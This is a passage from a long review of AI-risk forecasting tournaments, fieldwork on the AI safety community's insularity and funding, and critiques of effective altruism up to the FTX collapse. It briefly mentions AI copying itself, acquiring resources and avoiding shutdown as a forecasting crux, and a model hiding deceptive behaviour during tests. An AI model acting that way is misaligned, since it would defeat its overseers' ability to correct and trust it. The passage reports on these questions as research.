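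The sceptics and the concerned group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the remaining gap.

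The participants also looked for cruxes, the rationalist term for questions whose answers would change someone's mind about a larger one. They wanted cruxes that would be settled by 2030. Suppose a worried forecaster gives catastrophe a 25% chance and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring result by 2030. After that result the forecaster would say 6.2%, and without it 29.7%:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

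The forecaster expects to learn something but can't predict which way it will move their estimate. Two people can expect their views to move closer only if they disagree about what will happen by 2030 and learning the answer would bring those views together.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics thought there was about a 1% chance of such a finding by 2030, but it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Without such a finding, the concerned group would worry less. Still, answering the question was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Several such results together might narrow it further, but the study did not test combinations, and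 people may be poor judges of how they would react to news.

The two sides agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work, and the concerned group gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life much worse, and the concerned group gave 40%. The two groups differed most over when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

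Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants began from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The researchers think this is mostly because people expect trusted peers to change their minds for good reasons. But if the members of an insular group all rely on one another in this way, a shared mistake could last a long time.

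### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
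| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Treating each result as a yes-or-no forecast gives the experts a Brier score of about 0.58 and the superforecasters about 0.82, both much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

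The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the superforecasters' probability. The results favour the experts' view of AI progress, but by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying these ratios. Multiplying them would be valid only if the results were independent. They were far from independent, because general progress in AI drove all four, and someone who underestimated it would be wrong on every one.

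On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. They had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts had predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. The experts had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters on AI, where their forecasts were more accurate.

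Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and assuming that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

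The institute had hoped that short-term results would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but so far they have not. Participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the long-term risks. One reason is that the people most and least worried about AI had made similar short-term forecasts, so no result could separate them by much. Steady growth and the early stage of explosive growth can look alike for years.

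More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The institute also announced a panel that will track experts' predictions of AI progress over time, much as economists have surveyed professional forecasters about inflation since the 1960s. Unlike a single tournament, repeated surveys would show whether experts change their estimates as AI improves.

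### Do people who worry about AI have a good track record?

Some effective altruists argue that people who worried about AI early have earned more trust. In the mid-2010s, when many computer scientists did not foresee how far existing methods would go, a few people in and around the movement built their careers on the guess that AI would transform society. They were right about its importance, which most governments and businesses were slow to see. These effective altruists think outsiders who once dismissed those people should now listen to their warnings about extinction.

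A commenter on the institute's announcement similarly pointed out that several of the strongest performers in Scott Alexander's forecasting contests, including Peter Wildeford and the group Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny, that these forecasters belonged to overlapping communities, and that anyone who shared their worries was more likely to notice the pattern.

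The AI benchmark results give the argument some support, since the group with more ties to effective altruism made the closer forecasts. But the argument also depends on the claim that powerful AI may kill everyone, which the tournament's sceptics rejected even though they accepted much of the claim that AI will be powerful. People also remember bold predictions that came true better than those that failed, such as the AI Futures Project's overestimates of progress in 2025.

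The tournament is a fairer test than anyone's memory because participants recorded their forecasts in advance. The more worried forecasters were no more accurate than the rest. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people with strong concerns about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. These participants also overestimated how worried others in the tournament were about AI in the long run. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. A more charitable reading is that someone who expects the danger to arrive in the 2040s has no reason to predict anything dramatic for 2024. Their misjudgment of other people's opinions is harder to excuse, and is what one would expect of people who mostly talk to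 those who agree with them.

### Better knowledge or a worried sample?

The experts may have given higher estimates because they understood the dangers better, or because people who already feared these dangers were more likely to study them and to sign up for a long tournament about them.

Better knowledge would explain why the experts predicted AI benchmarks more accurately, but it is a weaker explanation of the gap on extinction. If the experts knew something decisive, sceptics who spent 80 hours on the question and could restate the other side's case should have moved by more than 0.02 percentage points. Some expertise is hard to put into words, but these experts had eight weeks to explain theirs. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats, and knowing how AI systems work shouldn't make anyone an authority on nuclear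 war. Karger points out that AI could make the other dangers worse, which would link the estimates without general pessimism.

The difference in ties to effective altruism makes selection plausible. One commenter on the announcement added that joining a forecasting tournament is ordinary for a superforecaster but odd for a scientist, so the scientists who joined may have been unusually open to strange ideas. Still, an expert might have attended a meetup because their own research had already alarmed them. Karger notes that the experts' estimates were close to those in earlier studies, though worried experts may have been more willing to take part in those studies too.

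Selection could even have made the gap between the two groups smaller. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, and some of the most worried experts may have preferred to spend those months reducing the risks.

If he ran the tournament again, Karger would like to start from a clearly defined population, as the researcher Katja Grace did when she surveyed people who had published computer science papers. He could then compare the experts who agreed to take part with those who refused, and see how much of the gap came from selection. Selection probably explains some of the gap, but it can't explain why people who had studied one another's arguments for weeks, and who agreed that AI would outperform humans at most mental work by 2100, still differed more than a hundredfold on how likely it was to destroy humanity by then.

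## What field researchers found in the AI safety community

Field researchers have studied how people enter AI safety work, what they read, who pays them and how they check one another's claims. The main study is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues. They presented early results at Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked together.

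Ahmed and colleagues argue that people drawn to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". An epistemic community is a network of people who share ways of producing knowledge and are consulted for that knowledge. The term is neutral, and also describes the atmospheric scientists whom governments rightly listened to about the ozone layer. Ahmed and colleagues wanted to know how the AI safety community holds together and how its ideas reach people outside it.

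"AI safety" here means the work of people who worry mainly that advanced AI could escape human control and destroy humanity. Research on harms that AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests after a face-recognition error, is usually called AI ethics. It often competes with AI safety for money and attention, and Ahmed and colleagues did not study it in depth.

### How the Princeton team worked

Ahmed described the project in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink. The team began in 2022 by examining the grants made by the Future Fund, a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, to identify who was working on AI safety. They also interviewed people in the field and analysed its forums, careers advice, forecasts, papers and prizes.

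Starting from a list of one longtermist donor's grantees leads mostly to people whom longtermists wanted to fund. This is a sensible way to find a community, but it doesn't reliably show whether safety researchers in general belong to it.

Many of the people they found had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some philosophy or physics. These people had often read the same few books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Ahmed found most of her interviewees earnest. Not all of them called themselves effective altruists, and as early as 2019 she had met people who wore clothes with the movement's logo but said they just liked the community. She came to think many of them mainly wanted somewhere to discuss these ideas without being stigmatised.

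### Forums, forecasts, research and prizes

Ahmed and colleagues looked at four places where the community produces knowledge or recruits people. The first was its web forums and careers advice. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and discovers forums about AI and the future of humanity. The student then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings. Such a student can find books, a career and colleagues without leaving the network.

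The careers group 80,000 Hours runs a job board for the causes it recommends, and Ahmed noticed that its AI listings had spread from specialist organisations to Microsoft and the British government. The group ranks causes by importance, tractability (how much progress extra work would bring) and neglectedness (how few people are working on them). AI safety once scored highly on neglectedness, but Ahmed thinks it no longer should because it now receives so much money. Under the group's method, AI safety should then be a lower priority unless the danger now looks greater or easier to reduce.

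Forecasting gives the community numbers that outsiders can easily repeat. A journalist would struggle to summarise a long forum debate about whether an AI would seek power, but can print "25%" in a headline. Ahmed told Overthink that the community has created its own think tanks and polling organisations, whose statistics reach the media and policymakers. She does not consider this an abuse of those institutions, because other interests have long used them in the same way. But passing through them can give a number more authority even when no evidence has been added. An official who reads the number in a newspaper cannot tell from it how few people produced it or how much they disagreed.

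A forecast by the group Samotsvety shows how much a single figure can leave out. Eleven members estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe if someone built artificial general intelligence by 2070. Their combined estimate was 38%, but individual estimates ranged from 4% to 98%. The five who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining the group had a combined estimate of 23%. In the discussion of *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, a reader asked why the group's overall figure of 25% was about ten times the estimate on Metaculus. Someone replied by citing a member's strong forecasting record. That record is a reason to trust the group on questions about the next year or two, but not necessarily on this one.

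Much of the community's safety research appears on forums without peer review, and researchers build on one another's posts quickly because they think the matter is urgent. A large part of it concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour compatible with human values. Ahmed complains that people define the work so loosely that nobody can say whether it has made any system safer. She sees more value in limited technical fixes, such as a watermark that identifies text written by a chatbot.

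Peer review is slow, though, and universities no longer lead the field whose work they would review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that the breakthrough behind GPT could in theory have come from a university laboratory, but it came from OpenAI. The article concludes that by building their own intellectual world, safety researchers escaped academia's burdens but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

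Prize competitions bring new people to the community's questions by paying them to answer. In 2022 Beckstead's *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that bore on the fund's basic assumptions about AI. Entrants could also win by informing a panel of superforecasters chosen by an outside company. This was a real attempt to let outsiders judge, although the fund still chose the questions. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, then went bankrupt, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would probably never be paid. Open Philanthropy took up the idea with less money and different judges. *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* praised this sort of openness to criticism as good for the community. After one longtermist funder collapsed, another could replace its contest within months, which helps explain why Ahmed and colleagues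 found the community still strong after FTX.

### What fieldwork can say about whether the beliefs are true

How people came to hold a belief does not determine whether it is true. Someone may have learned about climate change from friends at a campus group funded by a rich donor and still be right about it. Ahmed and colleagues could have described every forum and grant accurately without learning anything about whether advanced AI will escape human control.

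Fieldwork can show how much weight to give the community's agreement. A thousand people agreeing is impressive if they reached the conclusion separately, but it adds little to the arguments in three books if they all read those books and then took jobs with one another. An observer can also find out whether anyone who stood to gain from exposing a mistake had the chance to look for one.

Observers may notice questions that nobody in the group asks and that no scoring rule can reveal. Ahmed thinks the AI safety community assumes that companies will keep spreading AI everywhere, and so rarely asks which tasks could do without it. She also wants journalists to ask the community's leading figures what society will have lost if they turn out to be wrong.

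She is far from neutral herself. She considers many of the community's fears speculative, called the public release of ChatGPT a marketing stunt, and compared how the field built its journals and venues to how race science once sought legitimacy. The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the editors' view that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish. None of this makes the team's observations false, just as a donor's money doesn't make a forecast false. But the question of how far friends and funders shaped the community's conclusions also applies to its critics.

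Some people in the field expected either disaster or utopia within three to five years. In 2024, Ahmed wondered what they would be saying once those years had passed. The earliest of these predictions can be checked in 2027.

### How effective altruists claim expertise

A community with few credentials in a subject needs some other reason for people to trust its judgment. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, looked for that reason in effective altruists' work on three causes: tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety. They combined 177 interviews from three earlier projects with 40 new ones. The interviewees included members of the movement and scientists and officials who had dealt with them.

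The researchers call the movement's main tool "metric work", which means creating and maintaining the measures that donors use to rank causes, and they show that whoever designs a measure can change the ranking. In the early 2000s, campaigners began to describe diseases such as leprosy and dengue as "neglected" because HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria received far more funding. In 2015 Max Dalton, who later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, counted HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria as neglected too, since they were still underfunded compared with other diseases. Dalton had a degree in philosophy, politics and economics and had never worked on tropical diseases. His definition suited donors who wanted to know where the next dollar would do the most good, but it removed the distinction that the specialists' campaign relied on.

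The movement also sometimes changed its estimates when the evidence changed. In 2012 Giving What We Can revised its figure for the cost-effectiveness of deworming pills after significant errors were found in the published numbers it had used. In 2022 GiveWell dropped a leading deworming charity from its list of top charities.

There was much less to measure with cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells instead of slaughtering animals. One interviewee guessed that effective altruists made up 20% to 40% of the people in the field. Animal Charity Evaluators, which grew out of the movement, admitted that its calculation for one cultured-meat charity was too speculative. When another charity predicted that the product could compete on price in about a decade, the evaluators thought 10 to 70 years was more realistic. Rationalists prize this kind of candour, but such a wide range gives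 donors very little help.

Some scientists and entrepreneurs in the field resented the newcomers. One scientist welcomed the money but disliked what seemed like dogmatic thinking and a lack of humility. A company founder complained about unqualified effective altruists announcing that they would start a company. Another interviewee had lost faith in the movement after watching people who knew little about the subject justify their spending with "some little, tiny equation". These critics wanted the same technology to succeed, so dislike of the cause does not explain their complaints.

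AI safety is the clearest example of how the movement's standard for expertise could shift. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, declined to recommend a grant to what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found. Karnofsky said he knew very little about AI research, and few of the people who should have known more had endorsed the institute. By 2016, when he ran Open Philanthropy, he had concluded that no academic field held the relevant expertise on the dangers of advanced AI. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom or MIRI's staff.

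In 2011, the lack of support from outside experts had counted against MIRI. By 2016, Karnofsky no longer believed that such experts existed, so the lack of their support could not count against anyone. He may well have been right, since few computer scientists had studied the question. But the change meant that a grantmaker was relying on people it might fund to judge whether their own subject mattered.

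Academics also had reasons to stay silent that were unrelated to the arguments. A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that he would have lost the funding that supported his students if he had worked on AI safety. A graduate student at first rejected the case for AI safety because it conflicted with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about the moral importance of future people, which made the stakes look larger and so raised the expected value of the work, though he had no new evidence about AI. Most of these AI interviews took place between 2016 and 2021, when the subject was far less respectable than it is now.

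Taillandier and colleagues conclude that effective altruists present self-appointed experts as more likely than academics to make morally valuable choices. Many of the people they quote sound less sure. One, who still gave mostly to malaria charities, called the enormous expected values used in longtermist arguments "kind of like magic numbers". Another asked how far a smart amateur could get by reading. A third said critics were right to point out that the movement's main advocates were self-taught, but thought the advocates had largely made up for it.

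### What insiders count as mistakes

People inside AI safety make some of the same criticisms. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with 17 experts in the field between March 2023 and February 2024. The last question was whether the community had made any big mistakes.

| Mistake | Interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
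| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to bring the leading AI companies into existence | 5 |
| Not thinking independently enough | 4 |
| Being too close to those companies | 3 |
| Calling for a pause in AI development | 3 |
| Underrating public opinion and government policy | 3 |

The counts are minimums, because not every subject came up in every conversation. Everyone interviewed took the idea of an AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously, so these are complaints from supporters of the cause. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, although several interviewees criticised it.

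The researcher Alex Turner objected to long chains of reasoning that nobody had tested. Such chains are less reliable than they seem, since an argument with ten steps, each 90% likely to be right given the ones before it, has only about a 35% chance of being right overall. Evan Hubinger, another interviewee, defended the early theorists by saying that they had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time. In the LessWrong discussion *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, one commenter answered that some experiments could have started years earlier. For example, researchers eventually found ways to attack strong Go-playing programs, but a suitable program had been available since 2017.

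The eight who called the field insular had different complaints. Two wanted better relations with AI ethics. Adam Gleave pointed out that stopping a chatbot from producing toxic text is a good test of alignment, and that both camps want independent audits. Two wanted more contact with universities, two thought that mathematicians and programmers undervalued other disciplines, and two disliked jargon such as "p(doom)". Ajeya Cotra criticised organisations that kept their research secret for fear of helping AI developers. She thought the secrecy was a sign of weak results, since the work had received little criticism and the researchers had apparently found nothing so impressive that they felt they had to share it. Holly Elmore suspected that some rationalists had kept the group small on purpose.

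The LessWrong commenter who had answered Hubinger agreed with much of the list, including the need for more contact with academia. The commenter had not really understood how research worked until attending a large machine-learning conference. But the commenter defended the jargon as useful and was undecided about AI ethics, having heard that its researchers had rejected attempts to cooperate. The commenter also thought that some of the community's behaviour was a reaction to two decades of being ignored by established scientists. If so, outsiders partly caused the group's insularity, but that would not make the group any better at catching errors.

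Another reader noticed that the list of mistakes included two camps' complaints about each other. Some interviewees wanted the field to be less extreme and to stop calling for a pause, while others thought it had been too friendly to AI companies and too slow to turn to the public. The field therefore could not fix every mistake on the list. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* objected that the interviewees were culturally close to Open Philanthropy, which funds much of the field. If so, their criticism of it is more striking, but the sample probably missed people who had left or had never fitted in.

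Ahmed and colleagues got a much smaller response. When a reader posted their abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the post drew three comments. One person found the text hard to read and could not work out its main point, the reader who had posted it explained that someone else had written it, and a third comment was about the paragraph breaks. Although the community pays for criticism, nobody in the thread disputed a finding or defended a practice. Members may have discussed the paper elsewhere.

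### Two proposals from researchers

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) object to the idea of alignment itself. Most of them worked on AI at Google DeepMind, but they were outsiders to the community's philosophy. In their account, people who talk about aligning AI with human values tend to picture a society with one deep goal, such as reducing suffering, and to treat disagreements as misunderstandings that enough thought would clear up. Leibo and colleagues think people want different things and always will, and that societies survive because they have ways of settling conflicts. They therefore worry that a project to align AI may end with one group imposing its values on the rest.

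They would rather have AI behave appropriately, which means following the expectations of each setting, as people do when they act differently at work and at home. They also think older fears rested on a wrong guess about how developers would build powerful AI. Safety researchers once worried about how to specify in advance that a cleaning robot may throw away a stray sweet wrapper but not a stray phone. A language model has already learned the difference from human writing.

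The argument about values fits what Ahmed and colleagues saw. A group with similar training and reading can easily mistake its own priorities for everyone's. But people with very different values may all want to avoid extinction, so the objection is stronger against plans for a perfect future than against efforts to prevent a disaster. The argument about technology now looks weaker, because a system that knows what people want may still not do it. Developers also rely much more than before on training that rewards models for results, which was part of the older fears.

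In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) accepts that alignment is a real problem and asks for stricter evidence. Showing that a model can solve equations only requires producing the solutions, but showing that it will never deceive its users requires ruling out behaviour that may be rare and that the model may hide during tests. Navaie proposes a written code with eight principles, including independent verification and a structured record of what remains uncertain. Journals, funders and laboratories could use it to score research. The code has four levels of disclosure for findings that might be dangerous or commercially sensitive, so secretive organisations like those Cotra criticised could have their work checked.

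To see how far current practice falls short, Navaie examined ten alignment papers.

| What Navaie looked for | Papers that had it |
|---|---|
| A substantial discussion of limitations or remaining risk | 9 of 10 |
| Results for worst cases or deliberate attacks | 4 of 10 |
| Adequate transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 |
| Independent verification of the main claim | 0 of 10 |

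These researchers were good at admitting doubt, but none of the ten papers cited an outside check of its main claim. Navaie scored every paper alone, and the sample is so small that the result is statistically compatible with a true verification rate as high as 28%. The pilot also had no comparison group of ordinary machine-learning papers, where independent checks are limited too, so it cannot show that alignment research is checked less often than other machine-learning research.

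In a separate review of eight papers, Navaie found that almost none stated the remaining risk as a number or kept an organised list of uncertainties. It is odd to find so few probabilities in the research that effective altruists and rationalists care about most, though many alignment researchers belong to neither group. If only one laboratory adopted the code, it would publish more slowly than its rivals, so Navaie expects little to change unless institutions act together. The few large funders who support much of the field could make outside checks a condition of their grants. Navaie is extending the first sample to at least 30 papers and plans to have a second person from outside the project score them too.

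## The charge of insularity, from a 2021 paper to the collapse of FTX

In *Big Picture AI Safety*, eight of 17 insiders called their own field too insular. Carla Zoe Cremer, who studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had made the same complaint about effective altruism as a whole several years earlier. She granted that effective altruists welcome small disagreements, but she worried that they mostly hire, fund and listen to people who share their basic assumptions. That would leave nobody well placed to notice when one of those assumptions is wrong.

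### Hiring people who already agree

In 2020 Cremer posted an essay on the EA Forum about the phrase "value-aligned". Organisations in the movement used it to describe the people they wanted to hire and the donors they trusted, but she could not find a clear public definition. According to *What actually is "value-alignment"?*, the phrase in practice means accepting a package of views, only one of which is wanting to do the most good.

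A charity that wants the most from every dollar has reason to prefer such people, because colleagues who agree on the basics spend less time arguing about them. But leaders who choose staff and grantees for agreement usually end up with people who share their blind spots. Other members defer to those leaders because they think the leaders are cleverer. A newcomer puzzled by a leader's decision can't easily tell whether the leader made a mistake or they failed to follow the argument, and they risk looking slow if they ask. Outsiders don't have this problem, but Cremer thought effective altruists trusted one another more than they trusted academic experts. If so, an outsider's objection would get nowhere until an influential member took it up.

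Her best evidence of agreement was a comparison of the moral theories that philosophers and effective altruists prefer.

| Moral theory | Philosophers | Effective altruists, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism, which judges acts by their results | 23% | 81% |
| Deontology, which starts from duties and rules | 25% | 3% |
| Virtue ethics, which starts from good character | 18% | 7% |

The gap is large, but it could have arisen without anyone being pressed to agree. A movement about doing the most good will attract people who judge acts by their results, just as a vegetarian society attracts people who don't eat meat. Cremer would reply that vegetarian societies don't try to steer the future of humanity. One commenter thought she had misread the ambition, and saw effective altruists who work on extinction as an interest group for future people, whose members can be as like-minded as they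 want. Much of the later dispute depends on which description of the movement is right.

In 2019 someone leaked Cremer a draft from the Centre for Effective Altruism, where staff were testing a score called PELTIV ("Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value") for people who attended the movement's conferences. The criteria included integrity, strategic judgment, IQ and being "value-aligned". Someone with an IQ of 100 lost points. People who worked on global poverty or climate change scored low, while those who worked on AI or for the movement's own organisations scored highest. Cremer described the draft in a Vox essay, *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023). The person behind the score told her that the Centre had dropped it, and one table was described in the draft as "crappy" and "uncalibrated". The draft shows what some leaders were willing to consider, but it is weak evidence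 of how the Centre chose people.

### The argument of *Democratising Risk*

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp applied the charge of insularity to the study of existential risk. Both were criticising their own profession, and Luke Kemp worked at a Cambridge centre in the field.

Cremer and Kemp begin with the field's shared assumptions, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". The most influential writers, above all Nick Bostrom, combine three beliefs. Transhumanists think it would be good for people to become something more capable than present humans. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, so they count extra happy lives as a gain. Strong longtermists think an action's effects on the far future can matter more than its effects now.

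These beliefs affect the field's definitions. Bostrom counted the permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, and he took that potential to mean reaching the highest feasible level of technology. A billion years of peaceful, fair life without much new technology would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would put the two in the same category. They accept that an unusual view can be correct, but think it risky to rely on one when the whole world will bear the consequences.

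Researchers who wanted to reject the dominant approach would mostly have been asking its sympathisers for funding. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given over $14 million to Cremer's own institute, $55 million to set up a Washington think tank on emerging technology, and $196 million for work on potential risks from AI. The technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn had co-founded Kemp's centre. Two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations between them, while one of the few papers to propose a different framework had 24. Cremer and Kemp rightly call this comparison imperfect, since Bostrom's papers had been out for longer.

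The errors they expected to go unnoticed included misuse of expected value. In one of Bostrom's examples, there is a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people could live in the future. Someone then cuts the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The expected number of lives saved is:

0.01 × 10⁵⁴ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³²

Saving a billion people today saves only 10⁹ lives, far fewer than the calculation assigns to a tiny reduction in risk. The multiplication is correct, but the tiny reduction would still come out far ahead if the estimate of the future population were a trillion times too high. No realistic discovery about the future could change the conclusion, so the evidence hardly matters. Cremer and Kemp compare this to a thought experiment in which a stranger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but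 the promised reward is so large that someone who strictly follows the calculation hands over the wallet.

Cremer and Kemp also feared what governments might do to prevent extinction. Bostrom had discussed a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that the state can stop anyone from building a catastrophic weapon. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers that they later kept, and the threat of extinction would be the biggest emergency of all. Cremer and Kemp think an authoritarian government could use the argument to justify such powers, though they do not accuse most longtermists of wanting this.

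They also asked in 2021 why scholars who thought new technology so dangerous rarely discussed how to stop it. That complaint is now out of date, because some people in AI safety have since campaigned for a pause in AI development, over the objections of colleagues. This suggests the community could change its mind on a large question, though the arrival of ChatGPT probably did more to cause the change than the paper did.

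Cremer and Kemp propose letting many more people help decide which risks are worth taking. They prefer deliberation, in which people hear evidence and argue before they decide. Surveys alone would be a poor way to involve the public, since a few examples of rare events were enough to change people's answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment.

### A hard paper to publish

Cremer and Kemp wrote 28 versions of the paper and showed it to more than 20 reviewers, about half of them chosen because they seemed likely to disagree. Many effective altruists gave careful, generous comments. Others, including senior scholars, urged them not to publish because they feared donors would stop funding the authors and their institutions. Cremer and Kemp lost friends and collaborators over the paper. Cremer also received about a dozen private messages, some from people thanking her and some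 from people who agreed but were afraid to say so. One correspondent thought about ten people controlled nearly all of the movement's resources.

Cremer and Kemp admitted that they did not know whether the fears about funding were justified. Nobody has shown that a donor punished them. But the expectation of punishment can keep researchers quiet even if no grantmaker ever punishes anyone. When a defender of the movement later asked for other examples of critics who had suffered, a group of anonymous critics replied that people who are afraid to publish leave few examples. They may be right, but this also makes it very hard to disprove the claim that fear silences critics.

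Cremer and Kemp put the paper online in December 2021, and forum users left 253 comments. William MacAskill replied on the forum that Cremer and Kemp's experience pained him, and offered to fund in-depth criticism of the movement's ideas and how people put them into practice. An academic publisher later included a version of the paper, *Democratising Risk* (2024), in an anthology on global risk.

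Cremer took funders at their word and sent them a list, *EA Structural Reforms*. The proposals she was fairly sure about included these:

- protect and support whistleblowers in the movement's organisations;
- publish every institution's funding sources and report conflicts of interest in grantmaking;
- have each institution halve its reliance on EA donors within five years, so that it must persuade outsiders that its work is good;
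- make funding decisions collectively within five years, after trials with small sums;
- give the main talks at conferences to outside academics who disagree with effective altruism.

She was less sure about others, such as a separate foundation with a guaranteed budget for investigating the movement. In February 2022 she spent an hour in MacAskill's office arguing for such measures. He told her that opinion among the leaders was quite diverse. She wrote in Vox that they adopted none of her suggestions.

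The leaders had at least one good reason to hesitate. Effective altruists look for causes that most people neglect, and voters tend to prefer causes they already know. A popular vote in 2010 would probably not have sent money to AI safety or to campaigns to help caged hens. Cremer's plan tried to allow for this by giving experts extra weight and starting with small sums. But this objection can't explain why conflicts of interest weren't published, since publishing them wouldn't have threatened any neglected cause.

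### A contest for critics

In June 2022, organisers from the movement opened a contest for criticism of effective altruism. It drew 341 entries, and in October the judges awarded $120,000 to 31 of them. The top prizes went to work on GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model, on a well-known method for predicting when powerful AI will arrive, and on population ethics. Smaller prizes went to criticism of the movement's own organisations.

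Few charities pay strangers to find fault with them, and someone who finds an error in a spreadsheet helps the charity. But Cremer wrote that effective altruists congratulated themselves on the contest and left alone everything that could have made a difference. *How democratic is effective altruism really* draws a similar conclusion from its writer's experience, that the movement encourages criticism that doesn't threaten its money or its ideology.

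Scott Alexander had argued almost the reverse that summer. He thought effective altruists enjoyed sweeping criticism, such as a warning that they were too arrogant, because they could all agree with it without having to do anything. Specific criticism hurt more because it named a decision and the person who made it. The two views are more compatible than they seem, since Cremer's list was sweeping in its aims but specific about what each organisation should do, which by Alexander's account would make it uncomfortable to hear.

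The contest is better evidence of openness to argument than of willingness to give up control. The judges could reward an essay without committing any organisation to follow it, and nobody had promised that an organisation would even reply. Cremer had proposed a firmer commitment, in which members would vote each year on their worries about the central organisations, and one of those organisations would promise in advance to address the worry that got the most votes.

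### FTX as a test

Six weeks after the judges named the winners, FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by the movement's largest new donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, went bankrupt. When Bankman-Fried was a young man, MacAskill had advised him that he could do more good by earning a lot and giving it away than by working for a charity (Carmichael 2023, *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*). FTX had lent billions of dollars of its customers' money to Alameda Research, a trading firm Bankman-Fried had founded. The New Yorker's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity* puts the losses at $8 billion to $10 billion or more. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

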